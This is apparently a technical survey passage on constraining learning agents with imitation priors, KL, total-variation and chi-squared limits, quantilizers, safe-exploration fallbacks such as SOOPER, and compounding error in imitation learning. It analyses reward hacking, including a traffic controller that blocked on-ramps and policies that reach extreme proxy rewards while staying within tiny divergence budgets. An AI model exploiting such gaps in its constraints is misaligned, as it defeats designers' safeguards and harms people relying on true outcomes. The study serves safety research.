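Some driving agents limit KL(human ‖ agent), with the human first. This is the order that maximum-likelihood fitting uses, and it is lenient about undemonstrated behaviour. Suppose an agent follows the demonstrator in a fraction 1 − ε of episodes and does something no demonstrator has ever done in the rest. Each demonstrated episode is then 1 − ε times as likely as before, so

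$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{agent})=-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

Holding this to 0.1 nats still allows a fraction ε = 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of the agent's behaviour to be entirely undemonstrated, however bad or alien that behaviour is.

Total variation distance has the same defect. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 lets any event, even a previously impossible one, become up to one percentage point more likely.

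Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an agent that maximises its reward under a limit on total variation distance from the demonstrator. The only actions it takes with higher probability than the demonstrator are those with the highest expected reward. The proof is by contradiction. If some other action had gained probability, the agent could move a little of that gain to a reward-optimal action, which would raise the expected reward without increasing the total variation distance. So the original policy can't have been the best one allowed.

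The theorem matters because designers use a limit precisely when they distrust the highest rewards. Under a total variation limit, the agent uses all its freedom to make the actions that a faulty reward rates highest more likely, even though the demonstrator's policy is known exactly and fully trustworthy. A KL penalty also lets other highly rated actions become more likely, and it keeps the probability of actions the demonstrator never takes at zero.

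To compare the limits on equal terms, each one in this table is just loose enough to admit a quantilizer with q = 0.01:

| Limit on the agent | Highest probability of the one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| Stay inside the support | 100% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.99 | 99% |
| KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| No plan more than 100 times as likely as under the demonstrator | 0.01% |

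### How small allowances at each step add up

The budgets above cover a whole episode, but many algorithms set a budget for each step instead. A budget of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, which is enough to raise the probability of a plan from one in a million to 76%.

Suppose a demonstrator moves left or right with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps. An agent that moves left 57% of the time diverges from the demonstrator by just under 0.01 nats per step, and someone watching a few moves would notice nothing odd. On average, the agent ends 140 steps left of where it started. The demonstrator ends at least that far left only about once in 200,000 episodes, even though it takes each of the agent's individual steps half the time.

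A strict cap at each step stops the agent from using its whole allowance at once. With a cap of 0.01 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million action can rise only to about 0.16% at any one step. But if the action is available at all 1,000 steps, the agent's chance of taking it at least once can reach 79%, compared with 0.1% for the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues point out that a budget for the whole lifetime has a different weakness, because the agent can imitate the demonstrator faithfully without using any of the budget and then use all of it later.

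Quantilizers have a similar problem, but their allowances multiply. An agent that quantilizes at each step with q = 0.99 drops only the lowest-ranked 1% of the demonstrator's behaviour each time. Over 1,000 steps, the cap on the probability ratio grows to (1/0.99)^1000, or about 23,000, so a plan that the demonstrator would follow with probability one in a million can reach a probability of 2.3%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ranking whole plans once, at the start, keeps the original cap, but there may be far too many plans to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

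### Limiting the states visited

A designer can also compare the two policies' occupancy measures, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their insulin simulation. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less.

The theorem concerns an agent trained on a proxy reward that has correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A controller of self-driving cars that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The correlation did not hold in these states, which human drivers rarely cause.

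Write Δ for the agent's average reward minus the demonstrator's, in standard deviations of that reward under the demonstrator. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the agent stays within the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures: divide the agent's share of time in each state and action by the demonstrator's, average this ratio over the agent's own visits, and subtract 1. The proof separates the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part with variance 1 − r². When the agent changes where it spends its time, the average of the leftover can rise by at most the square root of its variance times χ².

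With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, the subtracted term is 0.6, so the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. At this divergence the proxy can rise by at most 1 standard deviation, so the largest guaranteed true improvement is 0.5 standard deviations. For some tasks the bound never gets above zero, even though a better policy exists, and the designer then can't guarantee any improvement over the demonstrator policy.

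A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts rare events much more strictly than a limit on KL. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the agent is held to that value, an event that takes up one millionth of the demonstrator's time can take up at most about 1% of the agent's. The KL budget allows 38%, and the quantilizer itself allows 0.01%.

The correlation r is hard to estimate from a sample because rare disasters can dominate the true reward's variance. Suppose r is 0.8 in a sample of 10,000 steps, but once in a million steps a disaster lowers the true reward by 10,000 times its usual standard deviation. The sample will almost certainly contain no such disaster, yet disasters account for about 99% of the true reward's variance. If the proxy ignores them, the real correlation is only about 0.08.

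### Why a limit on actions can miss a change in outcomes

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a negative result about penalties on the average divergence between actions, under KL, chi-squared or any of a wide class of other measures. For each such penalty, however the designer scales it, there is a task in which some policy beats the demonstrator on the penalised objective but earns a lower true reward.

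The construction uses a bad state that scores highly on the proxy and that the agent can't leave. Suppose the demonstrator enters it with probability 1% at each step and the agent with probability 2%. Their actions differ by about 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps the demonstrator is in the bad state 63% of the time and the agent 87%. In a long enough task, doubling a tiny probability can change where the agent ends up while keeping the difference at each step very small.

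The argument relies on averaging over steps. A cap on the total divergence over an episode does limit the states visited, because two policies can't differ more in the states they reach than in their whole trajectories. The theorem is therefore consistent with the advice of Cohen and colleagues to set a budget for the total divergence.

In experiments, the value of limiting occupancy varied. Without any limit, the traffic controller's true score fell from the reference policy's −2,280 to −57,380. The best KL limit on actions improved on the reference policy, with a score of −1,330, as did the best chi-squared limit on states and actions together, with −1,150. A chi-squared limit on states alone gave only a slight improvement, to −2,180. In a simulated pandemic, limits on actions gave almost exactly the reference policy's score of about −12.3. The best occupancy limit reached −10.2, still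 far below the −2.7 of a policy trained on the true reward. Nobody can compute occupancy divergences exactly in such large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate them, and the theorem's guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

For a language model that writes one response to one prompt, the distinction disappears. Only one sequence of words leads to any given text, so limiting the KL divergence of the word choices also limits that of the texts. This does not hold in general when the model's environment responds unpredictably, as it may in long conversations or when the model uses tools. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition of a correlated proxy and develops a method based on robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case within a set of possibilities.

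### Reward errors with heavy tails

A policy can have a KL divergence from the demonstrator close to zero and still gain enormously in the wrong reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the agent's reward as the true value V plus an error X and ask how often extreme errors occur under the demonstrator. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. They prove that if the demonstrator's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

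Such a policy raises the total probability of outcomes with rewards above t to 10/t, which adds about 10 to the average reward. If the demonstrator exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000. For t = 1,000,000, it is only 0.0003 nats, because the agent needs the extreme outcome only once in 100,000 episodes. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t became.

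This policy behaves like the demonstrator almost all the time, so its true value hardly changes unless the rare outcomes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the theorem, which shows that an agent can earn huge rewards with no gain in true value over the demonstrator. Whether the agent also causes a catastrophe depends on what it does in that one episode in 100,000.

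The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect training with a fixed penalty to more often increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about algorithms that hold the divergence at a target level, because they think the true value is then likely to end up near the demonstrator's.

Their positive result needs stronger assumptions. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and their example shows why it matters. Suppose errors occur only for outputs of ordinary quality, within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for very high reward then finds mostly ordinary outputs with large errors, and the true value never rises above that range, even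 though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

A quantilizer also selects by reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error in the reward is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the outputs with the very highest rewards are on average no better than the demonstrator's. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore gain almost nothing, and its cap on harm would be looser.

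To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, they examined two reward models, networks trained to score a language model's responses. Most of the samples looked light-tailed, though one set of random texts was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would take over 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so there may be worse ones.

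A designer can avoid the heavy-tail problem by bounding the reward, as designers of many game-playing agents do when they clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Bounding does not help if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, because a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. A bounded error can also still do damage if the penalty is weak, as when an overrating of 10 made the agent take a harmful action 96% of the time.

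Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL limits on the states visited. Under a chi-squared limit, by contrast, the average reward can rise by at most the standard deviation of the demonstrator's rewards times √χ², provided those rewards have finite variance. In the example above, increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

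## Theorems that let demonstrations or a safe fallback replace open exploration

The limits so far compare the agent's policy with the demonstrator's. Researchers have proved theorems about two other ways to replace exploration with prior knowledge, and neither requires the agent to act like the demonstrator. Demonstrations can show the agent how its environment responds to actions, so it doesn't have to find out by random trials. A policy that the designer knows to be safe can also take over whenever a trial becomes too risky.

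### A crash during manual exploration

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an alternative to E3, an algorithm that steers the agent towards states and actions whose effects it can't yet predict. Once E3 has an accurate model of everything the agent can reach, it finds a near-optimal policy, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. But E3 would make a helicopter try the manoeuvres that crash it, and could cause an explosion in a chemical plant.

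The researchers' own helicopter had already crashed during exploration by a human pilot, who was testing its limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This put so much strain on the rotor head that it disintegrated in mid-air. An agent that treated a recording of that flight as a demonstration would have learned that the movements that destroyed the helicopter were normal.

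### Learning the dynamics from a teacher

Abbeel and Ng propose the following loop:

1. Record a teacher performing the task many times, and average the reward the teacher earns.
2. Using all the recordings so far, fit a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Find a policy that is close to the best possible one in this model.
4. Run that policy on the real system and record what happens.
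5. Stop if the policy earns about as much as the teacher. Otherwise, add the new recordings to the data and return to step 2.

The designer has to know the reward function in advance, but not the dynamics. In each trial, the agent makes its best current attempt at the task, so it never acts only to explore. Abbeel and Ng call such an attempt an exploitation policy.

Their main theorem lets the designer choose an acceptable shortfall α and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Write U for a policy's expected total reward and π_T for the teacher's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loop stops with a policy π that satisfies

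$$U(\pi)\ \ge\ U(\pi_T)-\alpha$$

The number of rounds, and the numbers of demonstrations and tests that suffice, grow at most polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ, the length of the task, the maximum reward and the size of the environment. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states. It also covers continuous environments in which the next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. An earlier helicopter model by Ng and colleagues had this form.

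The theorem guarantees performance near the teacher's, which may be far from optimal. The proof holds even with bad demonstrations if they visit good parts of the state space, but the loop stops as soon as the agent matches the teacher. The final policy may also reach the teacher's score through quite different actions, since the agent uses the demonstrations to learn about the helicopter and never tries to copy the pilot.

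### Why the loop has to end

The proof relies on a result called the Simulation Lemma, which says when a model is good enough to evaluate a policy. Suppose the model's predictions are within ε of the truth, in total variation distance, for a certain set of states and actions, and that the policy leaves this set in at most a fraction η of trials. If a trial has H steps and each step pays at most R, the model's estimate of the policy's total reward is wrong by at most

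$$H^2\varepsilon R+\eta HR$$

For example, in a ten-step task that gives at most 1 point per step, ε = 0.005 and η = 0.05 limit the error to 1 point. The model can be arbitrarily inaccurate in places the policy hardly ever visits.

With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so it correctly predicts the value of the teacher's policy. Abbeel and Ng prove that this prediction stays correct however the agent collects its later data. The agent could have chosen the teacher's policy in step 3, so the policy it did choose must have a predicted value at least about as high. If that policy then does much worse than the teacher on the real system, its predicted value was too high. By the Simulation Lemma, the policy must be visiting states and actions that the model predicts poorly.

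A disappointing policy therefore collects the data that the model lacks. In the ten-step task, with an allowed shortfall of 1 point, each disappointing policy has at least a 1 in 160 chance per trial of reaching a poorly modelled state and action. With finitely many states and actions, the model predicts each combination well after a limited number of visits, and after that no policy can disappoint. For the linear case, the proof shows that large prediction errors become too rare for policies to keep disappointing indefinitely.

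The explicit bounds are far too loose for planning an experiment. If the ten-step task has ten states and two actions, and the designer accepts a 5% probability of failure, the proof requires about 17 trillion demonstrations and allows about 8 trillion disappointing policies. The theorem is valuable because it shows that these numbers grow polynomially, whereas the random search that Whitehead analysed can take exponential time.

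### Whether greedy trials are safer

Abbeel and Ng write that "exploitation policies tend to be more benign" than exploration policies. They had tried many dozens of exploitation policies on their helicopter, and none had deliberately jerked it back and forth as the pilot had. This experience is useful, but it comes from one kind of machine and the proof does not rely on it. The theorem limits how many policies can fall short, but not how badly any of them can perform. In the theorem, a crash is a trial with a low reward, and it improves the model like any other failure.

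There is also reason to expect some greedy trials to be dangerous. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model may badly underestimate the cost of situations for which it has little data. A policy that minimises predicted cost then tends to lead the agent into those situations. For an agent that learns its model from a single batch of data, their bound on lost performance grows with the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. A quantilizer caps a similar ratio, but an agent that is free to follow its model has no such cap, and the ratio is infinite if its policy visits a pair that never appears in the data.

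Ross and Bagnell also address the case where the true dynamics fall outside the class of models the agent considers, as they always do for a real helicopter. In their version of the loop, half of each round's data comes from the agent's current policy and half from a fixed source, such as further expert demonstrations, so that the agent's own data doesn't outweigh the expert's. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the fixed source covers well, provided some model in the class predicts the combined data accurately.

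Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using a computed controller as the expert. The tasks were hovering and a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a point while keeping its nose towards it. Abbeel and Ng's loop improved on its first policy and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first round. Their version kept improving and eventually hovered better than the expert. While training for hovering, they cut short any trial that strayed too far from hovering, because a real helicopter would have needed rescuing at that point. Neither theorem provides this protection, which came from a rule they added.

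### Keeping a way back to a safe policy

An algorithm can limit the harm done in trials if the designer specifies what counts as harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the designer declares a cost, separate from the reward, and a budget d for the total cost of an episode. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), also needs a conservative policy that stays within the budget. The paper calls this the prior policy, but "fallback policy" is less confusing because the policy need not imitate anyone. A designer can train it in a simulator or on existing recordings, with a penalty for entering situations where its predictions are uncertain.

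As the agent gathers experience, it fits a model of the dynamics that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. Before taking an action a in state s, it estimates the total cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\bigr)\right]$$

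Here c is the declared cost, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. The λ term makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the expected cost under the worst dynamics the agent still considers plausible. The agent doesn't have to search for those dynamics, which would be intractable.

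At step t, the agent takes its own action only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. No person has to be available to intervene.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It considers a shortcut, after which the fallback policy would incur an expected cost of 3. If the amount added for uncertainty is 4, the total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. After a few more episodes, the agent may know the area better and the added amount may fall to 1. The total is then 8, so the agent may take the shortcut, even if the fallback policy never would.

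### What the safety theorem bounds

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The proof is by induction. At the start, following the fallback policy throughout would keep the expected cost within the budget. The agent takes its own action only after checking that it could switch to the fallback policy at the next step and still expect to stay within the budget, so it can always switch safely.

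The budget limits the average cost over possible episodes. If the budget is 1 and a crash has a cost of 100, the agent may crash in up to one episode in 100 on average, ignoring discounting. The probability 1 − δ doesn't rule out these crashes, because it is the probability that the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty. A designer can raise the cost of a crash to 100,000, so that the budget allows a crash in only one episode in 100,000. But the fallback policy must then crash no more often than that, which is as hard to verify as a tiny probability in an imitation prior.

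Discounting also weakens the bound for long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts only 0.7% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues list two topics for future work, which are limiting the probability of entering particular dangerous states and learning without resets between episodes.

### Practising in a model that ends the episode

The switching rule makes the agent safe but doesn't improve the policy it is learning. If that policy keeps choosing risky actions, the fallback policy will keep taking over and the agent will never do much better than the fallback.

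SOOPER therefore trains the agent's policy in simulated episodes, using the learned model of the dynamics. Whenever the switching rule would call the fallback policy, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from that point. Suppose a risky route would earn 9 points but immediately triggers the fallback policy, whose estimated reward is 5. A safer route earns 7 without triggering it. In simulation the risky route earns only 5, so the agent learns to take the safer one.

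SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus in simulation for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. When the agent later visits them in the real environment, the new data reduce the uncertainty penalty, and more actions pass the test. The bonus encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar situations as long as the pessimistic cost estimate stays within the budget. A penalty for departing from demonstrations would usually discourage this.

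Wendl and colleagues prove a second theorem, which bounds the reward lost during learning. Over N episodes, the total shortfall from the best safe policy grows no faster than Γ^{7/2}√N, where Γ measures how much the agent could learn from that many episodes. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. The theorem assumes that in every state the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. If the fallback's expected cost is higher in some state, the agent converges only to the best policy it can reach while switching to the fallback would still keep it within the cost limit.

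The bound on lost reward is loose for a fallback policy that acts almost deterministically. The proof uses data from the fallback policy's actions to learn about other actions, so it assumes that the fallback policy is a Gaussian that could choose any available action. A support limit based on such a policy would therefore not rule out any actions. The bound contains the factor exp(D²/2s²), where D is the largest distance between two actions and s is the Gaussian's standard deviation. For two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and s = 0.5, this factor is about nine million.

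### What the designer has to know first

The safety theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The randomness in the dynamics is Gaussian.
- The designer knows how sharply the next state, the reward and the cost can change when the state or action changes slightly.
- The designer knows an upper bound on the complexity of the dynamics, as measured by a quantity called the RKHS norm.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within its stated uncertainty everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ.
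- The fallback policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Vignola, Lee and colleagues point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that without prior knowledge no policy can be certified as safe, because any first action might be disastrous.

The complexity bound is especially hard to justify. Work on safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a system's parameters by trial while trying to avoid unsafe settings, uses the same kind of bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive the bound from what they know about a realistic system. If they set the bound too low, the algorithm may try unsafe settings, and if they set it too high, the algorithm can stop exploring. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for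 control* (2025) calls the need for this bound "a severe limitation". *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the bound from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. But that proof is for Bayesian optimisation, and SOOPER's theorem still takes the bound as given.

Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, also consider existing methods of this type too cautious and too dependent on well-tuned exploration bonuses. Their algorithm randomly samples a set of possible dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under all of them. It explores for information only when running the policy with the highest predicted reward would not provide enough.

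This approach still depends on the complexity bound. With four state variables, a 5% probability of failure and a constant reflecting the required accuracy set to 1, their formula requires about 490,000 sampled dynamics if the bound is 2 and about 11 billion if it is 3. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

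Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart and driving a car around obstacles. They trained each fallback policy under altered physics. The car's training model, for example, left out how the tyres interact with the ground, which the test model included. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and usually averaged costs and rewards over 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks throughout training. It earned at least about as much reward as any competing algorithm that also stayed within the limit.

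The agent also stayed within the limit when Wendl and colleagues broke the assumption of Gaussian noise by adding uniform random errors of up to 0.25 to controls that ranged from −1 to 1. It did so again when it saw the cart and pole only through three small greyscale images at a time. For a navigation task, they trained the fallback policy on two million recorded transitions and got similar results.

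The fallback policy can also help the agent learn, as well as keep it safe. In one comparison, the agent had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its fallback policy had trained on. When Wendl and colleagues replaced this fallback with a simple rule that brakes the robot, the agent still stayed within the cost limit but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

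The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a fallback policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five runs while keeping the measured cost within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the test with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the fallback policy while keeping the cost within the limit. The simulator-trained policy had done that driving, so neither test used human demonstrations.

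These results support the method more than the theorem. The tested version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and nothing guarantees that this estimate is calibrated. The networks could all make the same wrong prediction about a situation that none of them was trained on. Averages over 128 episodes also reveal little about accidents that happen once in 10,000. Accounting for disagreement did matter in Vignola and colleagues' test on a similar car. Over three runs, their algorithm kept the cost within the limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs during training.

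### Bounding cost and bounding resemblance

Abbeel and Ng's loop needs a teacher and a known reward function. It guarantees a good final policy but doesn't limit the harm done during learning. SOOPER limits the expected cost of every episode, but it needs a declared cost function, a safe fallback policy and much stronger knowledge of the dynamics. A KL budget or a quantilizer needs neither a cost function nor a model of the dynamics. It does need an accurate imitation prior, and it limits how far the agent's behaviour can depart from that prior rather than limiting cost.

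A bound on cost allows behaviour that no person would show. The race car's cost is its kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. A car that reached the goal in reverse, weaving between the tyres without touching them, would have a cost of zero. The reward function includes small penalties for strong or abrupt controls, but the agent may still take this route if it earns enough reward. An onlooker who expected ordinary driving could be surprised by every turn, and again when the fallback policy took over halfway through. If human drivers never reverse around the course, a KL limit measured from agent to demonstrator would forbid this harmless route.

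The two bounds also fail on different kinds of harm. If demonstrators clip a tyre in one run out of 20, an agent that copies them perfectly has a KL divergence of zero and hits tyres just as often. A tight cost budget would not allow this. But if someone puts a camera on the track and the designer forgets to include it in the cost, SOOPER's theorem does not protect the camera, and the agent will drive through it if that is the quickest way to the goal. An imitation prior might protect the camera, because human drivers steer around objects without needing a list of them, but only if the prior represents the camera well enough to predict that drivers would avoid it.

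A designer can combine SOOPER with an imitation prior, because SOOPER's safety proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its own policy. When Wendl and colleagues paired the switching rule with a different learning algorithm, CRPO, the safety theorem still applied, although the agent learned more slowly and lost the guarantee of reaching the best safe policy. A designer could similarly subtract a KL penalty for departing from the imitation prior during the simulated episodes. This would make the agent's own actions look more familiar without loosening the cost bound. The fallback policy would also have to act like a person to keep the whole episode recognisable.

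## Theory and tests of learned imitations in unfamiliar situations

A designer who doesn't know the demonstrator policy has to estimate it from recordings, and the estimate is least reliable in situations with few recordings. The agent can reach such situations by accident, because an imitation prior makes small mistakes and each one can take the agent somewhere the demonstrators never went. An agent that seeks reward may also gain by going there, because the prior is based on too little data about these situations to rule out many actions.

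### How small mistakes compound

Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that demonstrators visit. Over T steps, one might expect about Tε mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total can be much higher, because the imitator's actions determine which states it meets next. A car that drifts towards the verge gets a view of the road that no careful driver recorded, which makes its next steering error more likely. This growth is compounding error. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of an episode, their bound is

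$$J(\text{imitator})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+T^2\varepsilon$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square with a simple worst case, in which the imitator is completely lost after its first mistake. That mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins the remaining T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of ruined steps is

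$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$$

With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 4.9 lost steps in a 100-step episode and 368 in a 1,000-step episode, so making the task ten times as long increases the loss about 75 times. An imitator that recovered at once from every mistake would lose only 0.1 steps in the shorter episode and 1 in the longer one.

An imitator benefits most from being able to recover from its mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove that an imitator's total loss over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, a 1,000-step episode loses at most 5 steps. But ε must be measured in the states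 that the imitator itself reaches, and recordings of the demonstrator don't show what to do in those.

The DAgger algorithm collects the missing data. The current policy acts, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the recordings and trains a new policy on all the data. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., it did better than earlier methods. In DAgger's simplest form, however, the demonstrator only labels the states and never takes back the controls, so the early policies can crash.

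No method can avoid quadratic growth in every environment. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner with N episodes of demonstrations, there is an environment with |S| states where the shortfall is at least proportional to |S|T²/N. This holds even if the learner can question the demonstrator during those episodes. In a state that never appeared in those episodes, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads. Knowing the dynamics in advance reduces the T² to T^(3/2) if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

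### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

The quadratic worst case allows the demonstrator to follow an unrelated rule at every step. A neural network uses the same parameters throughout an episode, so every step of a long recording helps it learn one rule. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show how much difference this makes to behaviour cloning, which means fitting a policy to recordings with no further interaction. They assume that the designer fits by maximum likelihood and that the demonstrator policy is one of |Π| candidates. For a demonstrator who never varies, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

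$$\text{shortfall in reward}\ \le\ \frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of recorded episodes. The length of the episode does not appear. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a total reward of at most 1, about 14,000 recordings bring the shortfall down to 0.01, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn a point at every step, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with length.

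The proof counts episodes instead of steps. The imitator loses at most R in an episode where it disagrees with the demonstrator at least once, and nothing in the others. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. The demonstrator's recordings are therefore valid evidence of how the imitator will do on its own.

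The guarantee is weaker when demonstrators vary their actions, as people usually do. The shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√n, and if rewards come at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T².

Foster and colleagues tested the theory using trained neural networks as demonstrators. Each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator exactly. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, imitators did no worse relative to the demonstrator as episodes got longer. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, they did worse on longer sequences, which also require a more complex policy.

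A human demonstrator is not one of the candidate policies in a designer's list. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case using the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over trajectories. This distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. The paper shows that even when one candidate is very close to the demonstrator, maximum likelihood can select another whose squared distance from the demonstrator is larger by a factor proportional to T, the number of steps. The same is true of every method that adds up a separate loss for each step. A different estimator avoids the problem in principle but needs an impractical amount of computation. The problem can arise in robotics when the demonstrator acts on a memory of something that happened a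 minute ago, but the robot's policy depends only on the current camera image.

### Continuous actions

Counting disagreements works for discrete actions, such as moves in a board game or words in a text, but not for steering angles, because a learned driving policy will almost never match the driver's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 millimetres after 100 steps.

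An imitator's small errors can compound even when the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The proof uses two possible pairs of machine and expert that the learner can't tell apart from the recordings. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would destabilise the other one. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would imitate the expert badly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well makes at least one of the machines unstable, so small errors keep growing. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help, and neither does switching to another algorithm that learns only from the recordings.

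More complicated policies can escape this result. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built to be hard to imitate, and found that a diffusion policy had less compounding error than plain behaviour cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy executes four or eight actions between observations, reduced it further. A controller that did nothing made larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and it eventually outperformed every learned policy. If the machine itself is unstable, the worst-case error grows exponentially for every method that learns from recordings alone.

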